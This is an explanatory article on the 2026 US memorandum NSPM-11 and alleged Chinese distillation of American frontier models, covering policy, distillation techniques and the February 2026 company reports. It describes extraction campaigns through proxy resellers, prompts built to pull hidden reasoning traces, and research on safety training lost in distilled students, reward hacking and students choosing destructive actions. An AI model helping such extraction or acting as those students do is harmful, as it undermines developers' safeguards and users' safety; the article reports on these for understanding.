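# NSPM-11 and the US measures against Chinese distillation of frontier AI models

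## Background: frontier models, paid access and presidential memoranda

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on how the US military and intelligence agencies should use artificial intelligence. Most of it is about buying AI and deploying it faster, but one paragraph directs senior defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships within 120 days with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. The technique is common and usually harmless, but developers are in dispute over its use on a competitor's model without permission.

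The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) uses the word "distillation" once. The White House's *Fact Sheet* of the same day does not use it and refers only generally to "global threats". Neither text mentions China. Headlines such as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* immediately and reasonably linked the memorandum to China, but the basis for that link is in other documents: reports that American AI companies published in February 2026, a memorandum from the White House science office in April, and an advisory from three US security agencies in September.

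### Frontier models and how customers reach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In this dispute, the term mostly refers to four American model families: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in reply to a given text. Developers start with random weights and use thousands of specialized chips to adjust them over weeks or months, first on an enormous quantity of text and then on more selective examples and exercises. Besides the chips, they pay for researchers, data and failed experiments.

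Estimates of the total therefore depend heavily on what they include. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of training its V3 model at only about $5.6 million, a figure that covers chip time for the official training run but not the earlier research and trial runs. In their September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that they say DeepSeek got through distillation.

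Having spent the money, the leading American companies mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell the use of the model. (The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI has released a small one, gpt-oss-20b, and Chinese developers often release their best.) A customer can buy access in two main ways:

- An API is an interface for programs. The customer's software sends a question, the company's servers run the model, and the answer comes back as text. The company bills by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word.
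- A subscription is meant for a person, who pays a flat monthly fee to use a chat application or a coding assistant up to some limit.

Heavy users can pay much less per token with a subscription than through the API. That is probably why, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams. Companies also sell access through cloud providers that host the models and aggregators that offer many developers' models via one API.

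Customers do not hold the model's weights under any of these arrangements, but they do have a record of questions and answers, which can be used for distillation. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities, although its developer has never seen the teacher's weights.

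Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model and can run it immediately on suitable hardware, but must first break into a guarded network or find help inside the company. Distillation produces only an imitation, often a partial one, which the copier still has to pay to train. It requires no break-in, because the copier sends questions through the same channel as paying customers. Guards and firewalls around a data center therefore don't stop it, and a company that closed the channel would lose those customers too.

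Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the three agencies themselves call the technique "legitimate and useful". Unauthorized distillation is, first of all, a breach of contract, because the American companies' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs. Official texts call it a "malicious distillation attack" or "adversarial distillation", among other names. Lawfare, a national security law publication, also uses the term "model extraction attacks" and says the purpose is to improve weaker models "on the cheap".

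### Regional bans and the shortage of chips

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their APIs in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by entities in China or another region it does not serve.

Companies enforce such bans by checking details such as internet addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and ownership, all of which a customer can disguise. Gray-market proxy resellers do this for a fee. They open accounts in a permitted country, forward their customers' questions and hide who sent them. The September advisory uses the term "transfer stations" for these services. Using a reseller is not in itself a sign of distillation, since a programmer in Shanghai may just want help with code. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that MiniMax, one of the companies they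 accuse, used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, for internal software development as well as distilling from it.

A shortage of advanced AI chips is much of the reason Chinese developers distill American models. The US government has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Chinese developers do have such chips, but fewer than their American rivals. Good worked examples of reasoning or programming take a lot of computing to produce. When a developer collects them from an American model, that computing is done on American chips, and the developer pays only for the tokens. It still needs chips at home to train the student model, and more to run it for customers, so distillation reduces the number of chips it needs but doesn't remove the need for them.

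All three agencies describe DeepSeek's motive as cutting its compute and research costs. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, urged the White House to follow its April memorandum with measures on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

### What a presidential memorandum can do

A national security presidential memorandum is a written directive from the president to senior officials. Presidents have issued such directives since the late 1940s, often under new names. George W. Bush's were National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama's were Presidential Policy Directives. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) cautions that a new title does not necessarily mean a new purpose. The numbering also restarts. Trump's current series began on the day he returned to office,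 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025). Presidents have kept many of these directives secret for years or decades. NSPM-11 is public, apart from a classified annex.

The memorandum is addressed to fifteen officials, who must carry it out, including the secretaries of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), Energy and Homeland Security. Companies are free to decline, because the partnerships are only for "willing" ones. A closing clause says the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so a company that wanted the government's help could not sue to get it. The memorandum has one way to put pressure on companies indirectly. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with vendors whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its general policies. Those policies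 cover matters such as reliability and who can switch a system off, but not distillation. The memorandum also contains no penalty for a foreign developer that distills an American model.

A law, unlike a presidential directive, has to pass Congress, and the president has to sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. It can bind private companies and set penalties, and undoing it takes another law. A presidential directive remains in force when a new president takes office, but the new president can withdraw it with a signature. Trump used NSPM-11 to withdraw National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security. Congress also controls funding, so agencies can carry out NSPM-11 only as far as appropriations allow.

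The difference between a memorandum and an executive order is smaller, and official bodies have described it differently. In *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, Richards (2021) finds only one technical difference, which concerns publication. As a rule, the government must print executive orders in the Federal Register, its official gazette, if they have general legal effect. It prints memoranda there only when the president determines that they have such effect. Richards also cites a Justice Department opinion from 2000 that there is "no substantive difference in the legal effectiveness" of the two, because a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title.

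Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), had been more doubtful. In the summary of its 1992 report, *The Use of Presidential Directives to Make and Implement U.S. Policy*, GAO concluded that national security directives do not have "the force and effect of law", since presidents did not seem to issue them under powers granted by Congress. In the body of the report, GAO was less sure and called it unclear when, if ever, a directive could have that force. It had only five unclassified summaries to work from, because the National Security Council refused to show it the directives. Some of its reasons fit NSPM-11 badly, because GAO had in mind secret papers of general guidance, whereas Trump published this one and gave named officials tasks with deadlines.

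Their point about authority does apply here. Trump invoked "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but cited no statute for the partnerships. The omission hardly matters for officials who answer to the president, but it would if the government tried to use the memorandum against anyone else.

The April document, National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), ranks lower because it was signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rather than by the president. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it went to the heads of executive departments and agencies. Kratsios is also the president's science and technology adviser, whom the agencies must consult about the partnerships under NSPM-11.

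In the passage that Lawfare quotes, Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports this as an accusation against "China-backed actors", which is a stronger claim, since a private company can be based in China without the state's backing. The September advisory takes a position between the two, saying that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

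### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the defense department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In September 2023 it set up the AI Security Center as part of its protective work, inside its existing office for working with private companies. The NSA says the center's tasks are to detect and counter weaknesses in AI systems, build partnerships with industry and researchers, and promote good security practice. When he announced the center, General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, said that malicious foreign actors must not be able to "steal America's innovative AI capabilities", Breaking Defense reported.

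NSPM-11 makes this center the channel for the partnerships. (An undated NSA page describes a "Super Intelligence Security Center" with much the same mission, apparently the same office under a new name.) The agency's role has also been growing in other ways. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency was taking a key part in the government's voluntary program for testing new models, although its deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

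The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Under NSPM-11, the director shares responsibility for the partnerships and must prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks. It can order federal agencies to fix their systems, but it mostly gives private companies advice. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that, in the days before the signing, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it was preparing an order to agencies on AI-enabled threats. The FBI investigates crime and foreign espionage inside the country. The memorandum's paragraph on partnerships gives neither agency a role, but both joined the NSA in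 writing the September advisory.

The Commerce Department is not among the fifteen addressees, a notable gap because it has some of the strongest powers to act against foreign companies. It decides on export licenses and keeps the Entity List, the list of foreign organizations to which US exports need a license. In May 2026 it issued guidance meant to stop Chinese companies from acquiring advanced chips through affiliates abroad. NSPM-11 is a defensive measure, so penalties have to come from existing powers like these or from Congress. In April, a House committee advanced a bill to authorize sanctions (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026).

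### Timeline

- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, which TechRadar (2026) counts among the low-cost models that rivaled ChatGPT's.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each report distillation attacks on their models.
- **April 22, 2026:** The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.
- **April 23, 2026:** Kratsios sends NSTM-4 to the heads of federal agencies.
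- **June 5, 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11.
- **September 8, 2026:** The NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI by name.
- **October 3, 2026:** The 120 days for developing the partnerships run out.

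## How a model is trained on another model's answers

A developer who distills a model through an API needs only the teacher model's answers. The developer chooses the questions, cleans up the answers and trains the student model on them. Research groups have published their methods, often with open-weight models as teachers.

### From prompts to a tested student

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on this process, changing one step at a time and measuring how the student's test scores moved. The process goes like this:

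1. The developer chooses prompts. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. People had written some of the questions and models had generated others. Drawing on the best one or two sources worked better than mixing many.
2. A script sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can go out many times and bring back a different answer each time. Repeated asking enlarged a set of questions at least sixteenfold, and the larger sets produced much better students.
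3. The developer filters the answers. Software can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run a program against tests, and another model can judge the rest.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student. This means taking a model that already reads and writes well and adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answers.
5. The developer tests the student on questions it has not seen. Training examples that closely resemble test questions have to go, because the student could otherwise score well from memory.

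The final dataset held 1.2 million examples. After training on it, a student model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, solved 53% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. That was 15.3 percentage points more than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled.

Some of the findings went against common practice. None of the answer filters in the third step brought a significant improvement. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 although it scored lower on the same tests, so the most capable model isn't necessarily the best one to learn from.

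### The original form: matching probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name. They wanted a small network to do a large one's job on cheaper hardware, and they had full access to both. Their models sorted things into classes, for instance pictures by what they show. Such a model computes a raw score for every class and turns the scores into probabilities:

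$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $z_i$ is its raw score. Dividing by the sum over all classes $j$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Raising the temperature increases the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers, so the student can learn more from them. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model has a small chance of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot. Suppose the raw scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 6, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%, and the student learns little besides "car". At a temperature of 4, they are about 63%, 23% and 14%, and the student can also learn that garbage trucks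 are more like cars than carrots are.

Training then minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its targets. It has one part for the teacher's probabilities and one for the correct answers:

$$L = \lambda\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + (1-\lambda)\,\big(-\log q'_c\big)$$

- $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for class $i$ and $q_i$ the student's, both at the same high temperature $T$. The first bracket is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree.
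- $q'_c$ is the student's probability for the correct class $c$ at a temperature of 1.
- $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct answers than on the teacher's probabilities.
- $T^2$ makes up for a side effect of the temperature, which weakens the first part's pull on the student's weights by roughly that factor.

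In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small network trained the ordinary way made 146. The small network made 74 when it was trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they adjusted one number to correct for the omission, the small network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

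### Why an API customer trains on text instead

A language model also chooses among classes, but its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it chooses again at every position in the text. To copy it in Hinton's way, a developer would need the teacher's probability for every possible token at every position. An API usually returns only the text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples. Researchers call training on the text alone black-box distillation, and training with access to the probabilities or the teacher's internals white-box distillation. Even full probabilities would not always help, because two models often divide text into different tokens, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

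The standard substitute comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, began with the ideal of matching the teacher's probability for every complete text it might write. There are far too many possible texts for that, so they kept one text per prompt and trained the student to make it probable:

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log q_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

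In this formula, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the teacher's answer, which has $J$ tokens. The student has weights $\theta$, and $q_\theta$ is the probability it assigns to the answer's $j$-th token $y_j$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<j}$. A token adds 0.7 to the loss if the student assigned it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the student assigned it 1%. Training therefore changes the student most at the tokens to which it assigned the lowest probability.

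Kim and Rush used the teacher's most probable translation, or a close approximation to it. An API customer normally gets a random sample instead, which also works because, averaged over enough samples, the loss is the same as it would be with the teacher's probabilities for all possible texts. Sampling is less efficient, though, since the customer needs many answers to get the information contained in one list of probabilities. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) calls training on probabilities "soft" distillation and training on answers "hard" distillation.

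Hard distillation can yield very little improvement. Chi and colleagues, at Microsoft, collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 everyday chat prompts and trained several open-weight models on them. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the models' answers. The score of a student with 14 billion weights rose from 50.0 to 50.6 on prompts like those in its training data but fell from 49.1 to 48.2 on a different collection. This student had picked up more of the teacher's word sequences than a student trained with a better method, but its answers were worse. However, GPT-5-Chat itself scored only 51.7, so the test left little room for improvement.

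### Reasoning traces and trajectories

A developer can get more out of each question by collecting the teacher's reasoning trace along with its answer. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before answering. It may run to thousands of tokens, and the student can learn from each one. If the answer to a competition problem is 12, the student learns almost nothing from the number alone. The trace shows which method the teacher tried, where it checked its work and when it abandoned an approach. According to Guha and colleagues, this kind of distillation became possible when long traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini became visible to users.

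A customer who can't see the model's reasoning trace can ask the model to write a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts, which the company attributes to DeepSeek, that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This account may not match how the model reached the answer, but it can probably still be good training material if the steps are sound.

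Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, and their equivalent of a trace is a trajectory. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, defines a trajectory as the sequence of actions, observations and reasoning from one complete attempt at a task. The agent might read a bug report, open some files, edit one, run the tests, get an error and try again. A student trained on the trajectory learns to predict each of the teacher's actions from everything before it.

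*SWE-Next* (2026) is an open example of this with American teacher models. It had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini solve programming tasks, selected 3,700 of their trajectories, and fine-tuned a student model on them using eight Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020.

### The teacher as a grader

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often compute the reward by checking the result. It's much harder to write a program that scores an essay or a piece of advice, so developers have a strong model grade the answers, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading.

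Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how scores turn into training. For each question the model being trained writes a group of answers, 16 in their case, and the software compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers, $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. If a grader gives four answers 8, 6, 6 and 4 points, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable, and does not push the other two in either direction.

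Grading, unlike copying text, gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, including ones the teacher would never make. It also needs few output tokens, because a grade can be a single number. But the student keeps writing new answers that need grading for as long as training lasts. A developer who fears losing access to the teacher can collect a batch of grades and train a separate reward model to imitate them. DeepSeek did this with its own V3 model as the judge. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness.

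Models in training tend to exploit weaknesses in such graders, a problem known as reward hacking. For this reason, Guo and colleagues used rewards from models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Chi and colleagues trained a scorer to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's and used its scores as the reward, a method that requires only the teacher's text. With a fixed scorer, the student was writing excessively long answers after about 300 steps. This didn't happen when they kept updating the scorer as the student improved, and the student with 14 billion weights scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

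### DeepSeek's distillation of R1

In the best-documented large example of distillation, which is undisputed, DeepSeek used its own model, R1, as the teacher. In January 2025 it published R1 together with six smaller models, which it had made by training open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's outputs.

The training set had 804,745 samples, about 395,000 of them in mathematics and 211,000 in programming. To produce some 600,000 reasoning samples, the researchers had an intermediate version of R1 generate several answers to each question and kept the correct ones. They also discarded answers whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. The other 200,000 or so samples, on subjects such as writing and translation, came largely from the process DeepSeek had used for V3. DeepSeek then trained each student model on the whole set two or three times, with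 no reinforcement learning afterward.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. MATH-500 is another set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher, 671 billion weights) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
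| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The Qwen student with 32 billion weights is about a twentieth of R1's size and came within eight points of it on the AIME. For the row showing reinforcement learning only, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size for more than 10,000 steps without a teacher, much as it had trained R1. That took far more computing than distillation and gave worse results on all four tests.

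Guo and colleagues call distillation economical and effective but add that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation depends on someone first training the teacher model, and a student trained to imitate that model has no obvious way to surpass it.

### What the answers cost

R1's samples averaged 5,355 tokens. At about 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 samples come to 4 billion tokens, for which a buyer would pay $100,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens. The prompts add little to the cost, since questions of this kind are usually only a few hundred tokens long. If the buyer collects four answers for each one it keeps, the cost rises to $400,000.

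The cost of training a frontier model is usually not public. If it is $500 million, which is also an assumption, the answers cost 0.02% to 0.08% of that. Even if either assumption were off by a factor of several, the answers would still cost far less than training the model.

But the two sums pay for different things. The $100,000 pays for examples in a few subjects, and the buyer must already have a capable model to train on them. Producing that model is the larger job. DeepSeek trained the base model for V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, over a thousand times the 12 billion that a student model is trained on in three passes through a 4-billion-token dataset.

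DeepSeek also reports that creating the training samples for R1 took 5,000 chip-hours, which it values at $10,000, a tenth of the hypothetical API bill. Good examples are therefore cheap for anyone who already has a good teacher model. A distiller pays the API provider's markup on them but avoids the cost of building the teacher.

A much smaller number of answers can also be worth buying. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. Translation turned these into 10,750 examples in two languages, which the researchers used to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is getting repeated use from one expensive query.

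Trajectories are longer, often 32,000 tokens or more according to *SERA*, but a developer needs fewer of them. At 32,000 tokens each, the 3,700 trajectories in *SWE-Next* would total about 118 million tokens and cost about $3,000 if the API billed each token once at the assumed output price. The actual bill could be quite different, because an agent typically resends its history to the model at every step and the developer pays for it again as input.

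### What passes to the student

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than before this training on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse.

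The student models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also used a list 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's answers and 81% of the time afterward. The trained model also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, even when it was completely wrong, and raters without expert knowledge didn't notice the errors.

Imitation worked much better when the training examples resembled the test. On a test of factual questions, a model with 13 billion weights scored 20 before imitation training, 15 after training on the broad collection of conversations, and 27 after training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions, compared with 31 for ChatGPT itself.

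DeepSeek's results two years later mostly extend this second finding, although they look like a contradiction, because mathematics and contest programming are narrow fields with checkable answers. The students also started from stronger base models and trained on about 4.3 billion tokens, much of it reasoning, where Gudibande and colleagues had used at most 150 million. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, still shows the old pattern. It beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on both mathematics tests but scored 16 points lower on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge. A small model seems to hold a way of working through problems more easily than a large store of facts.

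In newer experiments, skill at using tools transfers as well. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that students trained to operate websites improved on all five tests. On one of these, which used business software that was not in their training data, they gained 18.2 percentage points. On the main test, a student with 9 billion weights matched a model three times its size that had not been trained this way. Students with 4 billion and 2 billion weights gained less, 11.1 and 6.1 points respectively.

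Results for coding agents are more mixed. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites scores of 40% to 51% for the best open-weight agents trained on trajectories, on a test of fixing real software bugs. Proprietary frontier models had passed 70%. Those figures are already old, and both groups have presumably improved since.

The choice of trajectories matters a good deal for long tasks. The usual filter keeps every run that ends in success, including runs full of detours. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) also considered how useful each step was and how long the run took. Students trained on only 1,800 trajectories chosen this way solved up to 10.8 percentage points more tasks than students trained on all the successful runs. Guha and colleagues had found little benefit in filtering answers to single questions, but a long run can include more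 bad habits and still succeed.

The student does not become an exact copy of the teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation made it harder for trained classifiers to tell a teacher's answers from a student's, but they could still do it.

### Whether safety training carries over

Anthropic warns that models built through unauthorized distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. It offers no measurements, but most published experiments support the warning.

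Part of the explanation is that AI companies often run safety filters on questions and answers separately from the model, and a student model can't acquire those filters by learning from the answers. When DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts designed to trick it into harmful answers, 85.9% of its responses were unsafe without the company's separate risk control system, compared with 4.3% when the system was on.

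A student model can learn to refuse requests as its teacher does, but only if the training data contains refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic when trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. A developer who wants coding and mathematics skills will ask the teacher about those subjects, where it has little to refuse. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that safety alignment breaks when a student sees only a medical model's harmless answers.

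Distillation can also damage the student's existing safety training. According to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families became more useful after training on a teacher's answers to harmless requests, but also more likely to comply with harmful ones. The experiments trained only a small set of weights added to each student, so the size of the effect in a full-scale distillation is uncertain.

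Training a student on a safer model's answers can make the student less safe, even when the goal is to pass on safe behavior. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to try to make students harder to trick in several languages. Trick prompts worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the students became easier to trick than before, and their reasoning got worse. The paper suggests several possible causes, including that small flaws in the teacher grew larger in the students.

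A student model can pick up unwanted behavior from training data that looks clean. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work on this effect, called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports the effect in agents. Although the researchers had filtered the training data, students of a teacher with unsafe behavior became more likely to choose destructive actions when their instructions were unclear, by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. The students still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, and results varied widely between training runs.

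Developers may be able to control which traits a student model picks up from its teacher. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) kept the gains in ability from ordinary distillation while greatly reducing the transfer of a preference for a certain animal, which served as a harmless stand-in for a bad trait. *DART* (2026) studied when a model should treat groups of people differently. Its student at first learned the teacher's reasoning without the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The researchers then audited the student's answers and trained it further to repair the harmful ones, and the finished model was more accurate and less toxic than the one they had started with. A company that distills Claude or GPT could likewise add its own safety training, so the student's safety depends largely on whether its developer does so.

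## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported in 2026

OpenAI and Google complained about distillation on February 12, 2026, and Anthropic followed on February 23. The three complaints differ considerably, although later accounts often merge them into one accusation against China. OpenAI accused one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and gave few details. Google named no one. Anthropic named three Chinese companies and gave a figure for each.

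### OpenAI's memo on DeepSeek

In its memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI wrote that it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, according to a Reuters report reprinted by The News. It said the accounts hid the source of their requests by sending them through third-party routers, services that pass requests along to its models. OpenAI added that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect the outputs of American models for distillation.

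According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI also described networks of unauthorized resellers and said that distillation on its platform came mostly from China and occasionally from Russia. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, said the same day that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

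OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had started investigating this suspicion a year earlier, shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reports that both companies said at the time that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT.

OpenAI based the new allegations on an internal review. Bloomberg did not report how many accounts or requests were involved, or how OpenAI linked the accounts to DeepSeek's staff. The use of routers proves little by itself, because OpenAI blocks users in China. The allegation about code written for distillation is more serious, but without figures it could describe anything from an experiment by a few engineers to a large program. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

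### Google's report on Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is mostly about hackers who use AI, but it opens with distillation. Google describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini show its full reasoning traces instead of the summary users normally see. The prompts covered a wide range of tasks, and Google inferred that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the traces, but it does not say how many, if any, the attackers obtained.

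Google attributes such attempts to "researchers and private sector companies globally". It doesn't name a company or country behind this campaign or any other distillation. Google was willing to name China elsewhere in the same report, which describes Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian groups that used Gemini for phishing, programming and research on targets. It also says that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google therefore treated distillation as a commercial and academic problem, separate from state espionage.

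Google's published report does not accuse Chinese companies of distillation, though others have said that Google did. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all blamed Chinese companies in February. In written testimony to the House select committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood said that all the major American AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, had accused Chinese companies. His footnote cites Google's report. Google may have told officials more in private. FDD also notes that outside developers had suspected DeepSeek of using Gemini for its 2025 update of R1.

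### Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 accounts that it calls fraudulent. It attributed this activity to three companies "with high confidence".

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers at the company |
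| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, coordinating tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, timing that fit the company's public product plans |

Metadata is the information sent with a request apart from its text. Anthropic doesn't say which metadata identified the researchers. It also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies told it they had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

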